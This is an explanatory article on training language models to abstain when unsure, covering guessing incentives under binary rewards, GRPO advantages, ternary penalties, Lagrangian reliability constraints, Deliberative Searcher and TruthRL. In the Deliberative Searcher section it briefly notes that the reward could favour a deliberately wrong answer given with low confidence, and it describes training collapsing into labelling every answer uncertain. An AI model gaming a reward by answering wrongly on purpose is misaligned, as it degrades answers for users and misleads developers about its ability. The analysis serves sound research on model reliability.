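# Reinforcement learning with a soft reliability constraint: training language models to answer only when accurate

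## How training for accuracy rewards guessing

Reinforcement learning with a soft reliability constraint trains a language model to answer a question when its answer is likely to be right and to decline otherwise. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model produces responses to a question, a scoring rule gives each response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. When answers can be checked, developers commonly reward only correct ones. A soft reliability constraint adds a second requirement, for instance that nine in ten of the answers the model gives be correct, and penalizes violations rather than forbidding them. Related methods pursue the same goal by applying a fixed penalty for errors, rewarding the model for declining, or training it to state its confidence.

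All these methods address the same problem, which is that rewarding only correct answers favors guessing over abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know"). If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.2 on average and abstention earns 0. Guessing would still earn more on average at 2% or 0.2%, because a wrong answer earns the same 0 as an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none.

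### From the reward to the update

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced. RLVR replaces the reward model used in earlier practice, a second network that scores responses roughly as human raters would, with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer with a reference answer. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective as the expected value of a reward that is either 0 or 1, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The objective has no term for abstention, so when the correct answer is "37", the response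 "I don't know" receives a reward of 0, the same as "36".

Much of the work on abstention uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, and judges each response against that estimate. GRPO does without the extra network and compares responses to the same question with each other:

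1. The model produces a group of n responses to one question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025)).
2. The checker assigns each response i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes the advantage of each response, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

4. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely, within a limit on how far a single step can go.

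Suppose that 16 responses to the 20% question consist of ten attempts, two of them correct, and six abstentions. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other 14 responses has an advantage of about −0.38. The update therefore discourages wrong answers and abstentions equally. Attempts still have a higher average advantage than abstentions, about +0.23 compared with −0.38, because both correct answers came from attempts.

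Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect on hard questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that questions on which the responses vary little in correctness receive larger advantages. A single lucky answer among 16 responses has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, whereas a correct answer to a question that half the responses solve has an advantage of 1. If no response is correct, all rewards are equal, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) sets every advantage in the group to zero. The pressure to guess therefore comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right. It may still spread to questions the model can't answer, since the same parameters produce the responses to both.

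This kind of training can greatly improve accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model trained with GRPO on two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for using the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An "I don't know" in the required format would earn the format reward, but so would a wrong answer in that format, so both would still receive the same total reward.

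### The argument from test-taking

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the best-known statement of the problem, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) look beyond reinforcement learning and divide the problem into two stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that this produces false statements even if the text contains none, because generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. The error rate in generation is, roughly, at least twice the error rate on that yes-or-no task. They also give a lower bound for arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

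Later training could in principle replace those errors with "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues go on to explain why this happens so little. They call a grader binary if it awards only 0 or 1 and always awards 0 for an abstention. They show that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever a test-taker believes about which answer is correct, because some answer always has a positive chance of earning the point. In their example, two models are identical except that Model A signals uncertainty when it is unsure and Model B guesses, and Model B scores higher.

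They also looked at how ten influential benchmarks award points. Nine, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair response that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that new tests for hallucination will achieve little while the main leaderboards reward guessing, and that the scoring of existing benchmarks has to change.

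The mathematical argument identifies the best response to a scoring rule, but how far training moves a model towards that response is an empirical question. The survey of benchmarks provides evidence of the incentives but doesn't measure their effect. Under RLVR, at least, grading affects behaviour more directly than it does through benchmarks, because the binary grade is itself the training signal. The incentive therefore operates even if developers aren't trying to improve their leaderboard rankings.

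### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to refusal

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama 3.1, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An instruction told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, so they could always abstain but were never rewarded for it.

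The tests consisted of questions without an answer. There were 600 mathematical word problems from a human-labelled set called UMWP and 1,032 factual questions from a set called SelfAware, one of which asks where all aliens are located. Another 246 problems came from the researchers' own set, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). To build SUM, they had OpenAI's o3-mini edit solvable competition problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it ambiguous. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and judged about 87% of the edits successful. All 246 test problems passed human verification.

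Refusal rates fell in all four models on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after it. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set, the refusal rate after training was 2% or less. The models' tendency to refuse was already weak, with average rates between 0 and 20% before training, and training removed most of it.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues tried replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and giving a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. Three of the four models then refused between 79% and 85% of UMWP. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, stayed at 4% and began to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data. Accuracy on solvable problems fell somewhat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 57%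 to 50% on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

This is good evidence that rewarding only correctness makes models refuse less often. It is incomplete evidence about guessing, because the test questions were defective and not merely difficult. Even in the amended training, answering "I don't know" to a solvable problem earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing at a hard problem could still earn more than admitting ignorance. The improvement on SelfAware is also hard to interpret. Two of the models went from refusing under 10% of its questions to refusing 94% and 99%, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But every SelfAware question in the test was unanswerable and every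 solvable test set was mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse all factual questions would have scored just as well.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists reduced abstention and worse calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches its observed share of correct answers) among the side effects of current reasoning-style training. But OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend more time thinking before they answer, left questions unattempted more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. Reduced abstention is an effect of particular rewards on particular models, and a different reward could plausibly reverse it.

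### Three outcomes and three measures

Accuracy alone cannot register any of this, since it lumps abstentions together with errors. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, counts them separately, and OpenAI has published the three outcomes for two of its models. Per 100 questions they come to this:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 52 | 1 |
| Correct answers | 22 | 24 |
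| Wrong answers | 26 | 75 |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Selective accuracy | 46% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, here 22 out of 48 for the first model and 24 out of 99 for o4-mini. The error rate is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. A leaderboard that ranks by correct answers puts o4-mini ahead by two points. But o4-mini gave 51 more answers than the other model, with two more correct and 49 more wrong. The models differ in more than how readily they abstain, so the table illustrates the measures but does not isolate the effect of any training method.

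No single measure is enough to judge a model. A model that abstains on every question has an error rate of zero, and a model that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the rest has a selective accuracy of 100%. Both models are useless, but only their low coverage shows this.

### The answer threshold

A ternary reward breaks the tie between errors and abstentions. It pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty. If q is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering earns on average

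q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when q > λ/(1 + λ), and this value is the answer threshold. A penalty of 1 puts it at 0.5, a penalty of 4 at 0.8 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. For the question with a 20% chance of success, λ = 1 turns the average gain from guessing into a loss of 0.6, and any penalty above 0.25 is enough to make abstention the better choice. In the SimpleQA table a penalty of about 0.04 already cancels o4-mini's lead.

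To set a desired threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and penalty in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, as some national examinations have done. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula yields 3.) Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, the threshold is again t.

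*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits this rule to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In Chow's setting, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the resulting rule as assigning a label only if its probability exceeds 1 − c. The threshold is 0.8 when c = 0.2, and setting c = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above. The 2020 paper also notes that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action when the threshold is 0.8. A model could therefore, in principle, learn when to abstain without learning to state how likely it is to be right.

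Chow's rule grew into a branch of machine learning called selective classification. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces its development through El-Yaniv and Wiener to Geifman and El-Yaniv. A selective classifier has two parts, one that predicts and one that decides whether to release the prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts with a given predictor and seeks a selection rule that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among released predictions below a chosen target, at the greatest possible coverage. Stricter selection can lower that error rate but also lowers coverage, as *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes, and researchers plot the two against each other as a risk–coverage curve. Reinforcement learning for abstention trains both parts together in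 one network, without the statistical guarantee on the error rate.

A threshold on each question is also stricter than a requirement on the average. He and colleagues show that if a model followed the rule perfectly and its q was the true probability, its selective accuracy would be at least as high as the threshold. It can be much higher. Suppose a model has a 100% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 50. With λ = 4, it would answer only the first 50, for a selective accuracy of 100%. If it answered all 100, its expected selective accuracy would be 80%, which exactly meets an 80% requirement, and it would be expected to give 30 more correct answers. A developer who wants 80% reliability overall and picks λ from the formula therefore gets a more cautious model than the requirement calls for.

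The rule describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. Che and colleagues argue that gradient-based training on a ternary reward can drift towards refusing everything. He and colleagues find that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove the effect of the penalty's size.

Four approaches aim to make abstention worthwhile when it is appropriate. A soft constraint sets a reliability requirement and adjusts its weight during training, using a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the model violates the requirement and falls when the model exceeds it. A fixed penalty sets λ in advance. TruthRL uses λ = 1, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value. Ability-based rewards vary the reward for abstention according to whether the model can solve the question. Confidence training has the model answer every question and report its probability of being right,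 and someone later sets the threshold for abstaining.

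## Reliability as a soft constraint with an adjustable weight

People who commission a question-answering system can often say how reliable its answers must be, but they are less likely to know how much to penalize wrong answers during training. With a soft reliability constraint, they specify the required reliability and the training algorithm sets the penalty.

With a fixed penalty, developers have to find the right value themselves. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the paper that introduced Reinforced Hesitation, describes the choice of the penalty λ as empirical and recommends basing it on development-set measurements such as the rates of wrong answers and abstentions. A value chosen this way may not stay right for long, because the selective accuracy it produces depends on the questions and on the model's ability, which changes during training. The strongest argument for an adjustable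 weight is that it can follow those changes while the requirement stays the same.

### From a requirement to a reward

Let C be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and W the share that it answers wrongly. It abstains on the rest. If at most a share ε of the given answers may be wrong, the problem is to

maximize C subject to W / (C + W) ≤ ε.

Reinforcement learning maximizes averages of rewards for single responses, and the ratio in this constraint is not such an average. Multiplying both sides by C + W and rearranging removes the ratio:

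εC − (1 − ε)W ≥ 0.

The left side is positive when the model is more reliable than required and negative when it is less reliable. A Lagrange multiplier μ, which is never negative, adds this quantity to the objective:

L = C + μ[εC − (1 − ε)W] = (1 + με)C − μ(1 − ε)W.

L is the average of a reward that pays 1 + με for a correct answer, −μ(1 − ε) for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. If q is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns (1 + μ)q − μ(1 − ε) on average. It therefore pays when

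q > μ(1 − ε)/(1 + μ).

After each batch of training questions, the algorithm measures C and W and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

μ ← max(0, μ + η[(1 − ε)W − εC]).

Too many wrong answers make the bracket positive, which raises μ and, with it, the threshold for answering. When the model is more reliable than required, μ falls and the model can answer more questions.

Dividing the three rewards by 1 + με doesn't change which policy is best, and it turns them into the ternary reward with an error penalty of

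λ = μ(1 − ε)/(1 + με).

Every μ is therefore equivalent to some fixed penalty λ. The two approaches differ in who sets the penalty and whether it changes during training. There is also a limit to how cautious the constraint can make a model, because λ stays below (1 − ε)/ε and the answer threshold stays below 1 − ε however large μ becomes. For a required selective accuracy of 0.8, the penalty stays below 4, the value that Chow's rule would give for a threshold of 0.8 on each question.

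### A worked example

Suppose a model faces five equally common questions, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.3 of answering them correctly, and the user requires a selective accuracy of 0.8. If each question comes up 100 times, the choices are:

| Questions answered | Selective accuracy | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three above 0.8 | 0.90 | 270 | 30 |
| Those three and the one at 0.6 | 0.825 | 330 | 70 |
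| All five | 0.72 | 360 | 140 |

With a cut-off of 0.8 on each question, the model answers three. The constraint on the average also lets it answer the question at 0.6, because the easier questions keep the average high enough. With ε = 0.2, any weight μ between 0.6 and 3 puts the answer threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, so the model answers four questions. The equivalent fixed penalties run from about 0.43 to 1.5.

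A developer who knew these probabilities could simply set λ = 1. But if the questions at 0.9 and 0.85 became as hard as the one at 0.6, the model would still answer four questions under the same penalty, with a selective accuracy of only 0.69. An adjustable weight would rise in response to this drop in accuracy.

The multiplier doesn't settle in this example, however. Suppose it starts at 0. The model answers all five questions, the bracket in the update is 0.8 × 0.28 − 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.08, and μ rises. Once μ passes 0.6, the model stops answering the hardest question. The bracket becomes 0.8 × 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.66 = −0.02, so μ falls until it is below 0.6 and the model answers the hardest question again. Since μ rises four times as fast as it falls, the model answers that question in about one update out of five. Over many updates its selective accuracy averages exactly 0.8, but if training stops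 while μ is below 0.6, the final model's selective accuracy is 0.72.

Real training should be smoother than this. A model's probability of answering changes gradually, and a small change in μ moves only a few of the thousands of questions across the threshold. Still, the model takes time to respond to a new weight, so the weight and the model's behavior can both overshoot. Adjusting the weight in smaller steps reduces these swings but slows the search for the right value.

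Fixing μ at exactly 0.6 would not solve the problem. At that weight, answering the hardest question earns 0 on average, the same as abstaining, so a model that violates the requirement by always answering it earns as much as one that never answers it. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) study how to make a language model as helpful as possible under a safety constraint. They caution that it is not always advisable to fix the multiplier in this way and treat the problem as unconstrained, a mistake they call the "scalarization fallacy".

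Their analysis also shows that a suitable multiplier exists if some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (the Slater condition). The constrained problem then has the same optimal value as the problem of finding the best multiplier, a property called strong duality, and the best multiplier has a finite upper bound. Wachi and colleagues' objective also penalizes drift from a reference model, which breaks ties like the one at μ = 0.6. In their setting, the right fixed weight does lead to the right policy. The warning is therefore best taken as one against choosing a weight in advance and assuming that the constraint will hold.

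For question answering, the Slater condition requires that the model can answer at least some questions more reliably than the user demands. If the user demands 99% reliability and the model is at most 95% reliable on any question, it can comply only by abstaining on everything. The multiplier μ would rise until the model did so, at about 24.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Constrained training was developed before it was applied to language models. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel, gives an algorithm for problems such as robot control, in which a learner maximizes reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. Each update keeps the cost approximately within that limit. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, is closer to the method described here because it subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and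 learns the weight.

SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) applied a related idea to selective classification. It trains the predictor and the selection rule together, minimizing the error on accepted inputs and adding a squared penalty when coverage falls below a target. A reliability constraint instead sets the tolerable share of errors and increases correct answers. SelectiveNet also keeps the coefficient of its penalty fixed rather than adjusting it.

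Safe RLHF applied an adjustable multiplier to language models, with helpfulness as the objective and harmlessness as the constraint. Wachi and colleagues describe Safe RLHF training as more complex and less stable than ordinary training from human feedback, and report that it often produces harmless but unhelpful responses. They were proposing an alternative, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses. Still, a model that learns to abstain also risks being too cautious.

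### Deliberative Searcher

The phrase "soft reliability constraint" comes from *Deliberative Searcher* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 preprint from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University. A revised version (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The system uses a search engine to answer questions and states a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer, but it doesn't abstain.

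It works in a loop:

1. The model reasons about the question and states how confident it is in its current hypothesis.
2. If it needs information, it sends a query and receives a list of documents, each with a title and the first 50 characters of text.
3. It chooses a document to read in full, then revises its confidence.
4. It repeats these steps as needed and finishes with an answer and a final confidence.

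In an example from the ACL version, the question is how many more blocks the language model BERT base has than the original transformer. The model's confidence is 4 after it finds that BERT has 12 layers, drops to 2 after an ambiguous search, rises to 8 when it reads that the original has 6, and reaches 9 after it reads another document. Yin and colleagues attribute the additional reading to a habit of verification that emerged from training. One selected example is weak evidence for this, especially since they acknowledge that the training objective does not use the intermediate confidences.

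The reward depends on the format, the answer and the final confidence. A response in the wrong format earns 0. A response in the right format earns 0.1, plus 0.9 if a separate language model judges the answer correct, plus a reliability reward with an adjustable weight. The reliability reward is 1 if the answer is correct and the confidence is at least 5, or if the answer is wrong and the confidence is below 5. Otherwise it is 0. Yin and colleagues call the weight λ, but it plays the part of μ above. The totals are:

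| | Certain (5 to 10) | Uncertain (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 + μ | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.1 + μ |

The constraint requires the reliability reward to average at least 0.9, so the certain-or-uncertain label must fit the answer in at least nine cases out of ten. The weight μ starts at 0.01. After each model update, the algorithm multiplies μ by exp(η(0.9 − U)), where U is the average reliability reward and η is 0.1. If U stayed at 0.5, μ would grow by about 4% per update and reach 0.1 after 58 updates.

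Unlike a constraint on selective accuracy, this one doesn't set the accuracy required of confident answers. Stating certainty adds μ to the reward with probability q, and stating uncertainty adds μ with probability 1 − q, so stating certainty has the higher expected reward whenever q is above 0.5, whatever the value of μ. Raising μ gives the label more influence relative to correctness but doesn't make the standard for certainty stricter. A user who wanted 95% of confident answers to be correct could not get this by raising the target from 0.9.

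The target may also be out of reach. In the five-question example, the best possible labels, certain for the first four questions and uncertain for the last, would fit the answer only 80% of the time. With a target of 0.9, μ would keep growing. Once μ exceeded 0.9, a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence would get a higher reward than an honest attempt on the question at 0.3. The reported experiments show no sign that the models learned to do this, since their accuracy rose above that of the base models, but the reward does not rule it out.

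A continuous version of the reward has the same threshold. It equals 1 minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The expected reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the best report is 10 if q is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. Proper scoring rules, in contrast, give the highest expected score for stating q itself. The shared threshold may be why the two versions performed so similarly at 7 billion parameters (7B), with an average accuracy of 0.35 for the original and 0.33 for the continuous version.

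### Training and results

Yin and colleagues trained models on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For these questions, the models searched an offline copy of Wikipedia. They were tested on the same three sets and on two harder ones, GAIA and xbench-deepsearch, for which they searched the live web. Training used GRPO with five responses per question. It took about 20 hours on 8 A100 processors for the 7B model and about 60 hours on 64 for the 70B-scale models.

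Yin and colleagues built the smaller model on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared it with models of its size, including R1-Searcher, Search-R1 and ReSearch, which were also trained to search. At the larger size, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a 70B DeepSeek model. They also tested three proprietary models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. All models had the same search tools, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether their answers were correct.

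The main result is the false-certain rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 5. It averaged 2% for the 7B model and 9% for the 72B model. Yin and colleagues describe the 7B result as a fall from 54%, but 54% is the rate for R1-Searcher-7B. The rate was 48% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 41% for the larger Qwen model.

These rates show how often the models are confidently wrong but leave open how often they are confident at all. The published accuracy, reliability and false-certain rates are enough to work out the rest. Per 100 questions, averaged over the five test sets, the approximate results are:

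| | Certain and correct | Certain and wrong | Uncertain and correct | Uncertain and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 48 | 0 | 31 |
| R1-Searcher-7B | 33 | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Deliberative Searcher-7B | 12 | 2 | 23 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30 | 41 | 1 | 28 |
| Deliberative Searcher-72B | 31 | 9 | 16 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 24 | 1 | 21 |

If a user interface hid every uncertain answer, the label would work as an abstention, and the false-certain rate would be the error rate. The 7B model would cover about 15% of questions with a selective accuracy of about 84%. It would give far fewer wrong answers than R1-Searcher-7B, but also fewer correct ones (12 per 100 questions instead of 33), because about two thirds of its correct answers are labeled uncertain. The 72B model would cover 40% of questions with a selective accuracy of about 78%. It would give as many correct answers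 as its base model and less than a quarter as many wrong ones, which is the method's best result in these experiments.

Unlike a model that abstains, though, Deliberative Searcher always shows an answer and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. That can be useful, since roughly a quarter of the uncertain answers from either size of the model were correct. The training incentives also differ. Even when μ is 0, a correct answer earns 0.9 more than a wrong one, and the reward never penalizes attempting a difficult question in itself, so the model can guess as long as it labels the guess as uncertain.

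Neither model reached the reliability target of 0.9 on the test sets, and both averaged 0.75. The 7B model came closest on GAIA, with 0.89, but it answered only 15% of those questions correctly, so labelling every answer uncertain would have scored 0.85. On xbench-deepsearch it scored 0.86, and labelling every answer uncertain would again have scored 0.85. Yin and colleagues interpret the results on these two sets as evidence of "genuine uncertainty awareness". The 7B results hardly support this, because low accuracy and low confidence explain most of the score. The 72B results are better evidence, with reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.65 for labelling every answer uncertain.

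Yin and colleagues also gave untrained models the documents that their trained models had retrieved, to separate confidence from search quality. On the three Wikipedia-based sets, the untrained 72B model had a false-certain rate of 23% and an accuracy of 47%, compared with 9% and 56% for the trained model. But reliability, the quantity in the constraint, was 0.74 without training and 0.73 with it, because training also raised the share of questions with a correct but uncertain answer from about 3% to about 18%. This is a good exchange for a user who fears confident errors most, even though the constraint as written counts both kinds of mislabelling equally.

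The confidence scores also helped when the model answered a question several times. The usual method, majority voting, picks the most frequent answer. Yin and colleagues instead added up the confidence scores for each answer and picked the one with the highest total. With the 72B model, this method matched the 61.1% accuracy of 16-sample majority voting using only 4 samples. The 7B model needed 6 samples to beat its own 16-sample majority vote. When both methods used 16 samples, confidence weighting gained only 0.9 points at 72B and 1.9 points at 7B, so its main benefit is that it needs fewer samples.

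### Does the weight have to move?

Yin and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with a fixed weight of 0.1, leaving the other training settings unchanged. Around step 100, the model trained with the fixed weight began to state low confidence on nearly every question, and it did not recover. The run with the adjustable weight also drifted towards low confidence early on, but it recovered as accuracy and the multiplier both rose. The preprint reports accuracy about 10 percentage points lower for the fixed-weight run.

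A model that answers 30% of questions correctly can reach a reliability of 0.7 by labelling everything uncertain, and that label is the best one for any question with q below 0.5. This becomes a problem as the model improves, because if all five responses to a question are labelled uncertain, GRPO has no confident response to compare them with, and the reward can't favor confidence even where the model's accuracy justifies it. Starting the reliability weight at 0.01 may keep some variety in the labels until accuracy has risen.

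This explanation suggests that a smaller fixed weight, or one that rose on a preset schedule, might also have avoided the collapse, but the experiment tested neither. The adjustable weight responded to the constraint, but it also started at a tenth of the fixed weight's value. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some fixed weights may work for a given model, but argue that finding them takes a lot of compute and that the search must be repeated for each new architecture. They note that the same settings worked for their 7B, 72B and 70B models. That is a practical advantage, but comparing one fixed value with one adaptive run does not establish that the weight has to respond to the constraint.

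### From the preprint to SafeWork-R1

The ACL version added the experiment with shared documents, the voting results, the continuous reward and the figures for the 70B DeepSeek model, whose row was empty in the preprint. The main figures for the 7B and 72B models stayed the same, but the description of how the models were produced changed in ways that affect what the figures mean.

The preprint describes the 7B model as a checkpoint of a base model trained at Shanghai AI Laboratory, while the ACL version describes it as built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The preprint says the training data is a subset of the five benchmarks, which could mean three of the five or a selection of questions from all of them. The ACL version names three benchmarks as the source and treats GAIA and xbench-deepsearch as out-of-domain. When the preprint compares fixed and adjustable weights, both runs train without the reliability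 reward for the first quarter of training. The ACL version keeps the starting weight of 0.01 but doesn't mention a delay.

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a family of models for text and images, may explain the checkpoint. The models first learn from examples of long reasoning, then go through reinforcement learning for safety, values and general ability, followed by a stage that favors shorter reasoning. The fourth and last stage is the constrained search training of Deliberative Searcher, with the same starting weight and the same target of 0.9. On the four benchmarks that appear in both works, the published results of SafeWork-R1's 7B and 72B models are identical to those of Deliberative Searcher.

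The two names therefore probably refer to the same models. If so, the gap between Deliberative Searcher and the untrained Qwen models reflects all four stages, and the constraint accounts for an unknown part of it. The fixed-weight comparison has less of this problem because its two runs were trained the same way except for the weight.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab argue that accuracy and reliability trade off against each other and that setting their relative weights by hand usually fails to keep training stable. They also note that GPT-4.1 was more accurate than GPT-4o on the four benchmarks (49% against 36%) but less reliable (0.54 against 0.71). This comparison supports measuring reliability separately from accuracy, but it is little help in deciding how to train for reliability, since the two proprietary models differ in many unknown ways.

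### What "soft" gives up

A soft constraint applies to an average over training questions, so a model can satisfy it while being much less accurate on some questions than on others. The 72B model's answers labeled certain were correct about 91% of the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only about 61% of the time on MuSiQue. Someone who asks mostly MuSiQue-like questions would find the label much less trustworthy than it is on average. In the five-question example, a user who keeps asking the question at 0.6 gets a wrong answer 40% of the time, even though the model satisfies the constraint.

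Strong duality doesn't help with this, since it concerns the best policy for a given average. It also doesn't ensure that a particular network, trained on noisy batches for a limited time, reaches that policy. Checks on held-out questions, unlike training, can provide a statistical guarantee, but it may also cover only an average.

A much stricter constraint applies to each question separately. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026, manuscript under review) proposes testing the model on each question without changing the model itself. The system generates answers one at a time, checks each for errors, and updates a statistical bound on the error rate. If the bound shows that the rate is low enough, the system returns the next answer. If it shows that the rate is too high, or if the sampling budget runs out first, the system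 abstains.

Mohandas also points out that if a model is wrong 10% of the time and attaches the same confidence to every answer, no confidence threshold can bring the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, even if that confidence matches the model's average accuracy. But testing each question takes many answers. By the bound in the manuscript, certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence would take about 300 answers without an error. The system also needs a way to recognize errors while it is in use, and if it had one, it could often filter out wrong answers directly.

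Training under a soft constraint moves computation to the training stage, so the finished model can respond without repeated sampling, but it also builds the reliability requirement into the model. He et al. object to fixed penalties because a change in how serious errors are generally means retraining or choosing another model. The same objection applies to an adjustable weight, because it stops changing when training ends.

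## A fixed penalty for wrong answers

A developer can also set the error penalty λ before training and keep it fixed. Training then differs from ordinary RLVR only in using the ternary reward.

The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require updating a multiplier, training an additional network or labeling the questions that are too hard for the model. The model's successes and failures during training show which questions those are. The penalty also makes the weight given to an error explicit. With λ = 4, one wrong answer cancels four correct ones, and a hospital or a law firm can debate that figure without understanding the training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that any three rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors, in the usual order, are equivalent to a single threshold for answering, so the developer has only one number to choose.

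### TruthRL: a penalty of 1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set λ to 1. They define truthfulness as a weighted score:

truthfulness = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × abstention rate − w₃ × error rate.

By default, w₁ and w₃ are 1 and w₂ is 0, so truthfulness is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is also the average +1/0/−1 reward, so TruthRL trains for the same quantity used in its main results. A model that always abstains scores 0.

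The training algorithm is GRPO. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. A binary reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else gives both responses −1, so both advantages are zero. The ternary reward gives them 0 and −1, and after normalization the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the other response is correct, the abstention's advantage is −1.

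Under GRPO, an abstention has a negative advantage only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones in its group, since only then is the group's mean reward above 0. This is the 50% answer threshold applied to a group. Wei and colleagues credit GRPO's comparison within groups with preventing excessive caution, but they are not quite accurate in describing abstention as penalized whenever the group contains a correct answer. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the mean is −0.5 and the update still favors abstaining.

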